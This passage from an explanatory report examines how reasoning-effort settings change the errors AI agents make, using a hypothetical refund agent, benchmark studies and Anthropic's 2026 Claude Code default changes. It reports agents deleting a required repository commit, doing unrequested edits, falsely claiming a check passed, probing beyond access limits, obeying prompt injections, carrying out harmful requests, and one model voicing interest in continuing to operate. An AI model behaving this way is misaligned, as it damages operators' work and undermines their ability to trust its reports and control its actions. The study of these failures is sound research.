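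Escalation also requires that a failed attempt can be undone. A benchmark can restore the original files before the second attempt, but the refund company can't easily take back money it has paid, so the check would have to come between the agent's decision and the payment.

A task that fails its first attempt also takes longer, because the second run starts only after the first ends. Under a deadline, an operator can start the faster run and the reasoning run together, then use the reasoned answer if it arrives in time and the faster one if it doesn't. Barazandeh and colleagues estimated from recorded answers that this would do slightly better than the best single mode at each deadline, at 1.78 times the cost of reasoning alone.

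### Letting the model choose its own level

A model that could recognise hard tasks in advance wouldn't need a failed attempt to trigger more effort. Sun and colleagues gave each model the task description and a list of effort levels, and asked it to choose the lowest level that would still solve the task. The models' choices were not consistently better than levels assigned at random. Kimi K3 solved 79.5% of the original SWE-Bench Pro tasks either way, and choosing its own level saved only 3.1% of the cost.

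A task description may not reveal how hard the task is. A refund request can look routine until the agent opens the order and finds that the customer paid partly with a gift card. A failed check gives the operator information that the model didn't have when it chose how much to think. Adaptive thinking also helps here, because the model chooses after it has seen the latest tool results.

Researchers have also trained systems to make this choice during a run. *When Should Agents Think?* (2026) trains the agent to leave out reasoning that its later actions don't need. On four agent benchmarks, this substantially reduced the cost of reasoning while keeping or improving performance. The method requires a model whose weights the operator can train. *ARES* (2026) instead trains a small separate model, called a router, to read the history and pick the lowest adequate effort level for each step.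 The researchers created the router's training examples by finding the least effort that completed each step, so this method also requires a way to tell success from failure.

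## Which kinds of error become more common at low and at high effort

Suppose the refund company checks 500 decisions at low effort and 500 at high effort, and the agent gets 450 right each time. At low effort, all 50 mistakes are refunds paid without looking up the customer's earlier claims, and they cost the company an average of 20 euros each. At high effort, 45 mistakes cost 20 euros each. In the other five, the agent also cancels a second order that the customer wanted to keep, and each mistake costs 300 euros. Accuracy is the same, but the mistakes cost 1,000 euros in total at low effort and 2,400 at high effort.

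The 50-euro limit on refunds in this queue caps the cost of a wrong refund, but not the cost of a cancelled order.

The two kinds of mistake also need different safeguards. The company can prevent the five expensive mistakes by removing the agent's permission to cancel orders. Removing permissions doesn't help when the agent skips a search, so the harness has to run the search before every payment, or a person has to look up the earlier claims.

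Researchers have published much less about which kinds of error occur at each effort level than about average accuracy. Some of the evidence comes from providers' warnings, which give no figures, and some comes from single runs.

### Steps left out at low effort

Anthropic warns that Claude Haiku 5.5 may skip steps or stop early at low effort when its prompt is long. It also recommends high effort for work that requires strict instruction following, which suggests that Haiku follows instructions more loosely at lower levels. Both concerns apply to a refund agent that must strictly follow several pages of company rules in its prompt.

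According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, this larger model sometimes ends its turn before finishing a long task. It may list what remains, offer to continue, or stop at an ordinary obstacle such as a timeout. This happens more often at low and medium effort. For agents at those levels, Anthropic recommends adding a passage to the system prompt that tells the model to persist until it has finished the work. An operator who lowers effort and adds the passage has changed two things that could each affect reliability.

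Anyone who reads the agent's last message will notice most of these stops, because the agent often lists the unfinished work. Software that treats the end of a turn as the end of the task will miss them. At the refund company, the agent might end its turn by offering to process a refund, and nobody would know the refund was still unprocessed until the customer wrote again.

A skipped search is harder to notice because the reply to the customer can look the same without it. However, the harness can log every tool call, so a program can list the payments the agent made without a search. Skipped checks are even harder to notice because an agent may check something in its hidden reasoning. The log shows only checks run as commands, such as those Badertdinov and Golubev counted for Claude Opus 4.8.

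The mix of errors can change as accuracy rises. *SWE-Test* sorts GLM-5.1's failures to trigger a security flaw into navigation failures and constraint failures. Judging by the names, the agent either doesn't reach the flawed code or doesn't meet the conditions that trigger the flaw. In 60 trials per level with feedback, constraint failures fell from 32 at low effort to 23 at high effort, while navigation failures went from 13 to 14. The numbers are small enough that chance could explain why only constraint failures fell, and without feedback both kinds fell by similar amounts.

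### Work beyond the request at high effort

Extra thoroughness can do damage. In the Terminal-Bench task sanitize-git-repo, GLM-5.2 at max effort rewrote a repository's history while removing sensitive data. According to Sun and colleagues, the model deleted a commit (a saved version of the project) that the benchmark's test required.

A programmer might rewrite the repository's history because sensitive data can survive in old versions. Whether this is careful or harmful depends on what the owner wants to keep. In this task, the owner required the commit that was deleted, and even a thorough check for leftover sensitive data would not have shown that it was missing.

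Jozefiak (2026), in *I Maxed Out Fable 5 and Regretted It*, describes a milder case. On max effort, Claude Fable 5 rewrote files it had not been asked to touch and turned a two-line fix into a restructuring of the code. This is weak evidence that max effort caused the extra work, because it is one user's anecdote and includes no comparison run of the same job at a lower effort level.

Agents may also look for things they don't need. For example, GPT-5.6-sol tried to find existing answers online far more often at xhigh than at low effort. Sun and colleagues enforced the limit by blocking access, so these attempts don't show that the agent knowingly broke a rule. Operators can still expect a high-effort agent to test the limits of its access more often, at least with this model on this kind of work.

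Unrequested work is usually easier to detect than an omission, because it leaves changed files, sent messages or cancelled orders. The refund company could get a warning whenever the agent uses a tool that an ordinary refund doesn't require, but the warning may come too late if the agent has already done something irreversible.

### Self-checks that miss the mistake

In the dna-insert task, GPT-5.6-sol at its highest effort wrongly reported that its result met the numerical requirement. Sun and colleagues don't explain the mistake. An agent could make a similar one by using a different formula from the test's, and repeating the calculation would not reveal it.

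In the repository task, by contrast, GLM-5.2 apparently failed to check a requirement at all. Rechecking the DNA calculation with an independent tool might have caught the mistake there. To catch the repository mistake, someone would have needed to compare the finished repository with the list of things to preserve.

Extra checks help most when they fail independently. Suppose each check misses one mistake in five. Two independent checks would together miss

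0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04,

or 4% of mistakes. If both rely on the same misreading of the rules, they still miss 20%. A clerk who knows the rules is therefore a better second check than another pass by the agent.

A reviewer may also find it harder to reject a wrong result when the agent says it has verified it. The number of checks in a run is a poor guide to whether it succeeded, because Sun and colleagues found more checks at high effort even in failed runs. Both cases are single runs, so they illustrate how self-checks fail but not how often, or whether the same agents would pass on a second attempt.

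### Giving in to a teammate

*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest comparison of behaviour at two effort levels. Its benchmark, published in November, has 240 tasks on eight aspects of teamwork, such as refusing an unsafe shortcut, handling a conflict and taking initiative. In each task, a scripted teammate creates a problem and the researchers score how the model deals with it. They count only tasks that the model can solve alone when given all the facts, so a low score reflects poor teamwork rather than lack of ability.

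They ran six of their 18 models at two settings. Their "default" is the lightest reasoning setting the provider's API offers, which for Claude Opus 5.5 is lower than the provider's default of medium.

| Model | Lightest setting | High effort | Change in points | Cost at high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 76.6 | 82.2 | +5.6 | 3.3 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.5 | 79.4 | +2.8 | 4.3 times |
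| GPT-6.1 Sol | 74.5 | 78.7 | +4.3 | 4.4 times |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 71.0 | 76.8 | +5.7 | 4.8 times |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65.2 | 67.9 | +2.7 | 2.9 times |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 59.9 | 56.1 | −3.7 | 1.0 times |

Five of the six models improved, although Claude Sonnet 5.5's gain could be chance. In conflict tasks, however, all six did worse at high effort, by 0.3 to 11.7 points. In these tasks, the model must divide resources with a teammate who presses for a particular split and threatens to walk away. The model scores 1 for reaching the split worth most to the whole team, 0.5 for holding firm without reaching it, and 0 for giving in.

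Wu and colleagues matched runs at the two settings by task and random seed. In 66 pairs the model gave in only at high effort, and in 37 only at the lightest setting. If effort made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about six times in a thousand, so effort probably had an effect. The effect is modest because these models usually gave in at both settings. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 90% of runs at the lightest setting and 96% at high effort.

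Giving in also lowered the team's total score only slightly. In one negotiation over camping supplies, Claude Opus 5.5 first proposed the best split, worth 39 points, then accepted one worth 37 when the teammate threatened to leave. Across all 18 models at the lightest setting, deals made after giving in reached 93% of the best possible total. Deals made by holding firm averaged 90%, and some negotiations where the model held firm ended without a deal. An operator who cares about the total might not count giving in as an error.

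The refund company would care more if the agent gave in to customers who threaten to leave a bad review. The benchmark tests only pressure from teammates, so it can't show whether that happens. The company could test for it by comparing the agent's decisions on polite and threatening versions of the same request. It could also search its logs for cases where the agent objected and then agreed. In the benchmark, models pushed back at least once in 86% of the failed conflict runs in which they gave in.

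### Overlooking a problem that nobody owns

Wu and colleagues report that high effort raised scores by an average of 8.4 points on initiative tasks, where a problem is nobody's job, such as a colleague's unfinished order that will become more expensive after the weekend. The six models together did better on 46 of these tasks and worse on 19. They also gained 6.9 points on tasks where a teammate with an important fact becomes upset and withdraws.

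Kimi K3.1 Pro, by contrast, did worse at high effort. On the 28 initiative tasks it could solve alone at both settings, it passed 52% of runs at the lightest setting and 27% at high effort. Among its failed runs, it mentioned the problem in 5% at the lightest setting and in none at high effort. It wrote 26% more output tokens at high effort but made 54 tool calls per run instead of 89. It worked harder on its assigned task and read less of the shared workspace, where it would have found the other problem.

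High effort can therefore cause omissions too, though an operator who knows only that Kimi K3.1 Pro generates more tokens at high effort would probably expect it to inspect its environment more.

Failures of this kind are hard for a reviewer to detect. Across the 18 models at the lightest setting, only 12% of failed initiative runs contained any sign that the model had noticed the problem. In the other 88%, a reviewer would see an agent competently finishing its own work, and would detect the failure only if they already knew about the unowned problem.

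Wu and colleagues found that effort had almost no effect on resisting unsafe pressure or reporting misconduct. Average scores moved by at most 0.6 points, but they were already close to the maximum and had little room to rise. Harder tests might show a difference.

### Malicious instructions in tool results

A prompt injection is an instruction that an outsider places in text the agent reads, such as an email or web page, to make the agent do something its operator didn't ask for. In the refund queue, a customer might end an email with an instruction to approve the full amount. More reasoning gives the agent more opportunity to notice that this instruction conflicts with its task.

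Higher effort appears to reduce successful injections only slightly. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) reports that on the AgentDyn test, the first injection attempt against GPT-5.6-Terra succeeded in 19.4% of cases at low effort, 18.3% at medium and 17.6% at high. When the attacker had ten attempts, at least one succeeded in 48.4% of cases at low effort and 43.6% at high. Repeated attempts raised the risk far more than high effort reduced it. A company worried about injections would gain more from limiting what the agent can do after reading a customer's email than from raising its effort.

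*The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) compares reasoning off with reasoning on, which is a larger change than moving between effort levels. In simulated banking tasks, the small open-weight model Qwen3-8B followed injections less often with reasoning on. The rate fell from 36% to 29% for one kind of injection and from 45% to 38% for another.

Reasoning also made the outcome less predictable. With reasoning off, the situation at the moment the model read the injection accounted for 92 to 94% of the variation in whether the model obeyed. With reasoning on, this fell to 82 to 88%, though only one of the two declines is statistically clear. The share of situations in which the model sometimes obeyed and sometimes resisted rose from 4% to 9% for the first kind of injection and from 7% to 14% for the second. An operator who tests each injection only once could therefore learn less about an agent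 that reasons.

Reading the agent's reasoning wouldn't fully solve this problem. The agent discussed the injection early in its reasoning in most runs where it obeyed and in nearly half of those where it resisted, so checking only for such a discussion doesn't show whether the agent will obey.

*When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) tests coding agents that act in the physical world. Injections succeeded in 82 to 91% of cases at all five combinations of model and effort level. These percentages match 9 and 10 successes out of 11, so the test could easily have missed a moderate effect of effort.

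A provider's overall finding about a model may not hold at every effort level. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which covers pre-release testing, states that the model did about as well as Claude Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection evaluation it reports. A company that runs Opus 5.5 at low effort needs to know whether this also holds at that setting.

### Harmful requests

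A user or operator can also ask directly for something harmful. More effort could make an agent better at recognising the harm, but also better at carrying out the request.

The second effect seems to have dominated in *When Coding Agents Get Arms*. The share of attacks on GPT-6 Astra that led to an unsafe result rose from 72.2% at low effort to 75.0% at medium and 94.3% at high. These totals include harmful requests, injections and other tests; on harmful requests alone, the rate at high effort was 100%. No model refused a task or asked for confirmation at any level, even when the instruction was openly harmful. Because the agent never refused, greater capability could only make the outcome worse. Judging from the percentages, there were probably about 36 cases per level, enough to make the rise from low to high unlikely to be chance but too few to estimate its size well.

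*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) found the opposite pattern in gpt-oss-120b. The researchers scattered the parts of a harmful aim through a long text, so the model had to combine them to recognise the harm. More effort improved its safety score at every text length, with diminishing gains, and helped most where the model needed the most inference steps. The researchers caution against extending the result to all language models.

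The two results are compatible. Extra reasoning can help an agent that would refuse if it understood the request, but not one that understands and complies anyway. For example, a refund agent might benefit from higher effort when a fraud becomes visible only across several messages.

### Wrong answers in place of "I don't know"

According to *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi's commentary on Anthropic's system card for that model, higher effort often turned "I don't know" into a wrong answer. This matters because an agent that admits uncertainty gives the operator a chance to step in. The commentary gives no figures, and Anthropic has since replaced the model several times.

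An accuracy score can hide this change. Suppose the refund agent may pass a request to the clerk when it is unsure, and the company gets these results from 500 requests at each level:

| Outcome | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Right decision | 430 | 445 |
| Passed to the clerk | 50 | 10 |
| Wrong decision | 20 | 45 |

The share of right decisions rises from 86% at low effort to 89% at high effort, but the number of wrong decisions more than doubles. If each request passed to the clerk costs 3 euros and each wrong decision costs 20, the company loses 550 euros at low effort and 930 at high effort. It would notice the higher loss only if it counted requests passed to the clerk separately from wrong decisions.

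An agent can make a false statement while expressing doubt, or give a right answer with too much confidence. The failed DNA run contains a false statement at high effort, but one run can't establish a trend. Neither Sun and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues measured how well an agent's stated confidence matched its results at each effort level, so their findings give an operator no reason to assume that "I'm sure" is equally reliable before and after a change of effort.

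### When longer reasoning makes answers worse

Inverse scaling means that a model does worse as it gets more of something that usually helps, in this case reasoning. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, built tasks on which several models of the time became less accurate as they reasoned for longer. Some were simple counting questions with irrelevant details. In one, the model is told about an apple and an orange, and that there is a 61% probability that the apple is a Red Delicious, and has to say how many fruits there are. The answer is two, but a model may try to use the probability.

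The Claude models in that study became more distracted by such details as they reasoned for longer. OpenAI's models resisted the distraction better but relied too much on a problem's resemblance to familiar ones. When the task was to predict a number from data, longer reasoning could shift models from a sensible predictor to a misleading one. In a test of attitudes, Claude Sonnet 4 expressed more interest in continuing to operate when it reasoned for longer.

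The researchers chose tasks that might reveal this weakness, so the results don't imply that longer reasoning usually hurts. On ordinary exams, newer models mostly improve with effort. Sun and colleagues found that seven of eight models scored higher on the AIME 2026 mathematics problems at their highest effort level than at the lowest level that still used reasoning. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 72.3% to 97.3%. The exception was DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which fell from 96.3% to 95.3%, a difference that chance could explain.

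AIME problems contain few irrelevant details, so these scores don't show whether newer models have overcome the distraction that the 2025 study found. More effort can still lower accuracy on some tasks, as it did for a Gemini model on CaveBench's images, though perhaps for another reason. Customers' emails are full of details irrelevant to a refund. The company could add a few more to old requests and see whether the agent's decisions change at either effort level.

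### Errors by effort level

| Type of error | Direction of change | Evidence | Ease of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped searches and checks | More at low effort | Anthropic's warning about Claude Haiku 5.5, without figures; command counts for Claude Opus 4.8 | Hard from the reply; easier from a log of tool calls |
| Stopping early | More at low effort, and at medium for Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic's guidance, without figures | Easy if someone reads the last message |
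| Work beyond the request | Possibly more at high effort | One GLM-5.2 run; Jozefiak's anecdote | Usually easy from a log of changes, but sometimes too late |
| False assurance after a self-check | Possibly more at high effort | One GPT-5.6-sol run | Hard without an independent check |
| Giving in to a pushy teammate | More at high effort | Wu and colleagues, six models: 66 pairs against 37 | Fairly easy, because the agent usually objects first |
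| Overlooking an unowned problem | Less at high effort on average; more for Kimi K3.1 Pro | Wu and colleagues, six models | Hard, because the agent rarely mentions the problem |
| Obeying injected instructions | Slightly less at high effort, or no clear change | GPT-5.6-Terra in *Climbing the Hill*; small samples in *When Coding Agents Get Arms* | Possible by comparing actions with the original request |
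| Carrying out harmful requests | More at high effort for GPT-6 Astra; less for gpt-oss-120b | *When Coding Agents Get Arms*; *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* | Easy if the request is openly harmful; hard if the aim is scattered through a long text |
| Wrong answer in place of "I don't know" | More at high effort for Claude Opus 4.6 | thezvi's commentary, without figures | Hard unless the operator counts uncertain answers separately |
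| Distraction by irrelevant details | More with longer reasoning in some 2025 models; unclear for newer ones | Gema and colleagues' specially built tasks | Possible by adding irrelevant details to old requests |
| Misplaced confidence | Unknown | Not measured by Sun and colleagues or Wu and colleagues | Requires comparing stated confidence with checked results |

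## How the effort level changes without the operator's decision

The refund company could start seeing different errors even if nobody there changes the effort setting. If its software doesn't specify a level, the agent runs at a default. The provider sets one for each model, and the maker of the harness may set its own. Either can change its default at any time. In spring 2026, Anthropic changed the default for users of Claude Code, its coding agent, and later published an account of what happened.

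### Claude Code's default in spring 2026

Claude Code reads and edits a programmer's files and runs tests on them. When Anthropic added Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it set the default effort to high. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, some users then complained that the model occasionally thought for so long that the program appeared frozen. The long thinking also used more of subscribers' limited token allowance.

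In Anthropic's internal tests, medium effort gave slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks, and it avoided the occasional very long waits. On 4 March, Anthropic made medium the default in Claude Code and explained why in a dialog inside the program. Users soon began reporting that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added startup notices and a visible effort selector, but most users stayed at medium. Anthropic restored high as the default on 7 April and now calls the March change the wrong tradeoff.

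Anthropic doesn't say why most users stayed at medium. Some may have preferred it because it made their allowance last longer. Others may have dismissed the dialog, or never connected the setting with the worse results. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Pro subscribers couldn't change the default in Claude's desktop app or in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for non-programming work. So most users staying at medium is poor evidence that they were happy with it.

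The internal tests and the complaints could both be accurate. A small average drop can include a large drop on difficult work, and many of the complaints came from heavy users with complex jobs. Anthropic gives no figures for the drop, so outsiders can't check how small it was.

Anthropic changed the default effort value that Claude Code sends with each request, not the model's own default. Companies that called Opus 4.6 directly through the API were unaffected. A refund agent built on the Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's toolkit for making agents, might have been affected, because Anthropic lists the SDK among the products involved that spring. The dialog wouldn't have helped if the agent was working through a queue overnight, because nobody would have been watching the screen.

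The dates also depended on the customer's plan. Anthropic (2026) mentions only Max and Team subscribers in the Claude Code changelog entry that announces the lower default. It restored high effort on 7 April for Team and Enterprise customers and for people using an API key or a cloud service such as Amazon Bedrock, but not until 22 April for Pro and Max subscribers. An operator on a Max plan who relied on the 7 April date would have mislabelled two weeks of medium-effort runs as high effort.

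### Two other faults in the same weeks

Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes, and only one of them involved the effort level:

| Change | Began | Ended | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered to medium | 4 March | 7 April; 22 April for Pro and Max | Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 |
| Earlier reasoning deleted on every turn | 26 March | 10 April | Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 |
| Instruction to write less | 16 April | 20 April | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 |

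Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the history, so that the model can later see why it made an edit. Anthropic meant to delete old reasoning only once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the deletion repeated on every turn for the rest of the session. Claude became forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools. Users' allowances also ran out faster, probably because the altered history no longer matched the cached text, so more of each request had to be processed again.

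Losing earlier reasoning can do a lot of damage at an unchanged effort level, as Zeng and colleagues found with Kimi K3.

The instruction to write less set a limit of 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final reply, unless the task needed more. Anthropic had found no harm in several weeks of internal testing. When it later ran a broader set of tests, one showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

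Of the three changes, only the lower default was in force from 4 to 25 March. After that the changes overlapped and affected different users at different times. Anthropic writes that the early reports were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and that its own use and tests didn't reproduce the problems at first. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* attributes this partly to Anthropic's staff running different versions of the program from its customers. Anthropic has since promised to have more of its staff use the public version, to test more broadly, and to roll out risky changes gradually.

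InfoQ also quotes a user who pointed out that people notice a drop in quality when they work with the agent directly, but that in an automated pipeline the drop goes unnoticed until several tasks later. The refund agent runs in an automated pipeline. Anthropic needed weeks to separate three causes even with all its traffic to look at, so the company running the refund agent has little chance of doing so from a few hundred checked refunds.

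### What one user's logs can and can't show

The most detailed evidence from outside Anthropic is *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, by the GitHub user benvanik (2026). The press credited the analysis to Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. The analysis covers 6,852 Claude Code sessions and 234,760 tool calls between 30 January and 1 April. Claude itself did the analysis and wrote the text, ending with a plea to have its ability to think restored.

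| Measure | 30 January – 12 February | 13 February – 7 March | 8 – 23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to a file the agent hadn't recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

An agent that edits files without reading them looks very much like an agent at lower effort. But the decline in the table began before the default changed from high to medium, so that change doesn't explain how it began. The agent was already down to 2.8 reads per edit in the week of 16 February, more than two weeks before the change. It averaged 2.5 in the week of the change and 2.2 in the week after. The estimated length of its reasoning also fell mostly in February, from a median of about 2,200 characters to 720, and was about 600 after 12 March.

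Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied in the Hacker News thread *Issue: Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with Feb updates*. He named two changes that could have reduced reasoning: adaptive thinking, which became the default with Opus 4.6 on 9 February, and the medium effort default, which he dates to 3 March. Only the first came early enough to explain the February decline. Cherny added that Anthropic prefers not to change users' settings for them and would ideally have started Opus 4.6 at medium effort.

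He also said that a third change, which hid the model's reasoning from users in March, affected only the display. Claude might have mistaken reasoning missing from the saved logs for reasoning that never happened. This is a fair objection to some of the analysis, but not to the counts of files read and edited, which don't depend on saved reasoning.

The user's settings make the medium default an even less likely cause. The user who wrote the analysis said in the same thread that the sessions ran with max effort on and adaptive thinking off. If that was true throughout, neither of Cherny's changes applied to them. The user's own explanation was that Anthropic varied the amount of reasoning with server load. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* reports Anthropic's denial that limits on computing power led it to change the default.

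The work had changed too. In February the user ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of a project. In early March the user ran five to ten or more across ten projects. The good period also has less data, with roughly 1,200 edits against about 15,000 in the last column. Its first days came from an older model, because Opus 4.6 wasn't available in Claude Code until 5 February. Reads per edit fell from 21.8 in the week of 26 January to 6.3 the following week, so the measure moved a lot before either change Cherny named.

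A script that catches phrases such as "good stopping point" fired 173 times after 8 March and never before. This is one of the most striking figures in the analysis, but probably the weakest. benvanik added each phrase after Claude had tried to stop early, so the script may not have existed during the good period.

The logs show that this user's agent behaved very differently in March and needed far more correction, but not how much of that came from the effort level. Anthropic could measure this by comparing similar users who stayed at high effort with those who moved to medium between 4 and 25 March, but its account contains no such comparison.

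### New models and old labels

Changing models can also lower the effort level, as happens when an operator moves from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 without specifying an effort level. This doesn't have to make the agent worse, because a newer model may do as well with less effort. For example, Anthropic describes Claude Sonnet 5 at medium as comparable to Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high. But that comparison is about typical work, and the two could still differ on the refund company's tasks.

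The model can also change without the operator's decision. In Claude Code, an operator can select a model by an alias such as "best" or "fable", and Anthropic decides which version the alias refers to. Selecting an exact version makes an unchosen change less likely but doesn't rule it out. On 4 March, the day the default effort level fell to medium, Anthropic removed Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 from Claude Code on its own API and moved everyone who had selected them to Opus 4.6. In November it switched saved selections of Claude Fable 5.1 to the "fable" alias, which now refers to Fable 5.2. The switch was immediate on some plans and required the organisation's permission on others.

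The default effort level can differ between products that run the same model. For Claude Opus 4.7, the API default is high, but Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* gives the default in Claude Code as xhigh. A company that tests the model in Claude Code and then deploys it through the API, without setting a level in either, will deploy it at a lower effort level than it tested.

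Naming the level prevents all of these surprises except a change in what the label means, as happened between Claude Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 5.5. In an earlier case, according to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 followed the effort level more strictly than Opus 4.6, especially at low and medium, and limited itself to what the user asked for. If the refund agent on Opus 4.6 looked up a customer's earlier claims without being told to, it might stop doing so on Opus 4.7, even with the same prompt and the effort level still set to "medium".

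The available effort levels also change. According to Claude Code's changelog, Anthropic removed the max level on 10 March, yet Cherny was recommending it to dissatisfied users by 6 April. When xhigh arrived with Opus 4.7, Claude Code ran xhigh requests at high on models that didn't offer xhigh.

Many operators will encounter these changes because they follow the provider's advice. In *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, Anthropic tells users to start with each model's default. That is sensible for someone trying out a model, but the effort level may then change whenever the model does. In its API guide, Anthropic recommends setting the level explicitly.

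### Changes within a conversation or a run

With adaptive thinking, the amount of reasoning can vary widely at a fixed effort level. In July 2026, Moon sent Claude Sonnet 5 the same competition mathematics problem five times at high effort. One call cost 39 cents and gave the right answer. The other four cost little and gave wrong answers. The cheapest cost less than a tenth of a cent, which suggests that the model hardly reasoned on that call. Moon picked this problem as an illustration after seeing the results, so it is an extreme case. Across all 30 problems, 9 of the 150 high-effort calls used no reasoning tokens.

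The refund agent's log would show "high" for every one of those calls. *The Claude Code Nerf*, a commentary, reports that Cherny acknowledged the same thing in Claude Code, where adaptive thinking had given some turns no reasoning. Anthropic's changelog lists the medium default under 4 March, contrary to the commentary's claim that none of that spring's changes appeared in any release notes.

In Claude's chat apps, users can change the effort level at any point in a conversation, starting with the next response. In Claude Code, since 26 October 2026, typing "ultrathink" in a prompt has raised effort to xhigh for that turn on several current models, and typing it while Claude is working raises effort for the rest of the turn. When Anthropic brought the keyword back in March, it raised effort to high. Instructions containing the keyword that an operator wrote in spring may therefore produce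 a different effort level now.

Add-ons can override the setting too. Since March, a skill (a packaged set of instructions for a particular kind of task) has been able to include its own effort level, which replaces the operator's while the skill is in use. Agents that come with a plugin can do the same. The operator chose to install the add-on but may never have checked its effort level.

The effort level can also change in subagents, the helper agents that a main agent starts for part of a job. Claude Code's subagents normally inherited the session's effort level until 3 November 2026, when Anthropic changed the rule for subagents that run on a different model from the main agent. These now use the level saved for their own model, or that model's default if none is saved. If the main agent runs on Fable 5.2 at xhigh and hands a search to Haiku 5.5, the search now runs at medium unless the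 operator has saved another level for Haiku 5.5. If the search then misses a result, the main agent could make a wrong decision, and the operator would see only "xhigh" in the main session's settings.

Some effort settings expire when the session ends. Cherny wrote that in Claude Code, high effort carried over to later sessions, but max applied only to the current conversation. Kiro, another coding agent, saves an effort level chosen in its model menu but applies one typed as a command only to the current session. Two colleagues who both think they have set the agent to max could therefore be running it at different levels the next morning.

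### ChatGPT and Gemini

OpenAI's closest equivalent is automatic routing in ChatGPT. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* explains that a router can send a request to GPT-5.2 Instant, which answers without reasoning. Users who leave the choice to the router have accepted this, but some say it also happened when they had chosen a model themselves. In *Model selection not being honored*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user reports choosing GPT-5.2 Thinking with extended thinking and still getting what looked like Instant's answers, mostly on translations and grammar fixes. A reasoning model may also answer easy requests quickly, so these reports don't establish that ChatGPT switched models.

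In *GPT 5.2 Extended thinking webchat has unworkably slow token (4 tps) generation*, another forum user noticed that similar tasks, which used to take 30 minutes, now took 10 to 15. The user couldn't tell whether the service had become faster or the model was reasoning less. It's impossible to tell from the time alone, but a count of reasoning tokens could show which had happened.

Customers of OpenAI's API can more easily detect a changed default if they save the responses they receive. When Moon left the effort level out of test requests to GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, each response reported that it had run at medium.

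For Gemini, the main risk is switching between models with different defaults. An operator who doesn't set the level and switches from Gemini 4 Hydrogen to Gemini 4 Carbon gets a level with a lower label without choosing it, though the labels don't show how much the reasoning changes.

### High effort, stated and omitted

According to Anthropic's guide, setting effort to a model's default level has exactly the same effect as not setting it. Moon tested this on Claude Sonnet 5, whose default is high. On 18 July 2026, he sent it the 30 problems of the AIME 2026 mathematics competition, each five times with effort set to high and five times with effort omitted. He published the results in August.

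| Claude Sonnet 5, 150 calls each | High stated | Effort omitted |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 139 (92.7%) | 137 (91.3%) |
| Mean cost per call | $0.0803 | $0.0700 |
| Median cost per call | $0.0417 | $0.0409 |
| 95th percentile of cost | $0.317 | $0.244 |
| Calls with any reasoning | 141 | 140 |

Stating the effort level as high raised the mean cost by about one cent a call, or 15% (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 2.0 cents). Moon detected no difference in accuracy, but the confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 4.7 points better, and a gain near the upper end would matter to many operators.

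Taken at face value, the cost result contradicts Anthropic's guide. One possible explanation is that the server puts different text into the prompt when a request names the effort level, but there are good reasons to doubt that this happened.

The two median costs are almost the same, so the difference comes from a few expensive calls. The difference totals about $1.55 over 150 calls, and the single 39-cent call accounts for roughly a quarter of that. With only 30 problems and costs this uneven, a confidence interval can easily be too narrow. Moon notes that intervals from so few problems may not be exact.

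The order of the calls is another possible cause, because the call that stated the high level came first in every pair. If the service systematically favoured the second call, the result would look like an effect of omitting the level. Cheaper input can't explain the extra cent, because some whole calls cost less than a tenth of a cent, including the charge for reading the problem. The extra cent must come mostly from longer output. Each call was also independent of the one before, and a gradual change in the service during the day would have affected both calls in each pair about equally. Order is therefore a less likely explanation than chance, but only a random order could rule it out.

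Chance therefore seems the best explanation, and the documentation is probably right. Repeating the test in random order on a few hundred problems would settle the question. Meanwhile, an operator loses little by stating the level. Even if doing so costs more, it protects against the next change of default.

Moon argues more broadly that a customer buys a dated contract and not just a model, a point that holds whichever explanation is correct. The contract includes the model requested, the model that actually answered, the effort level (or the fact that none was set), the output cap, the type of service, the prompt, the prices and the date of the run.

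Leaving the effort and thinking settings out of a request has different effects on different models, even from one provider. In July 2026, Anthropic's documentation gave high as the default effort for Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable 5. But a request that omitted both settings ran without reasoning on Opus 4.8, with adaptive thinking on Sonnet 5, and with always-on thinking on Fable 5. Moon's test requests confirmed this for Fable 5. They showed no reasoning on the other two, which on Sonnet 5 could just mean that the question was too easy to trigger it.

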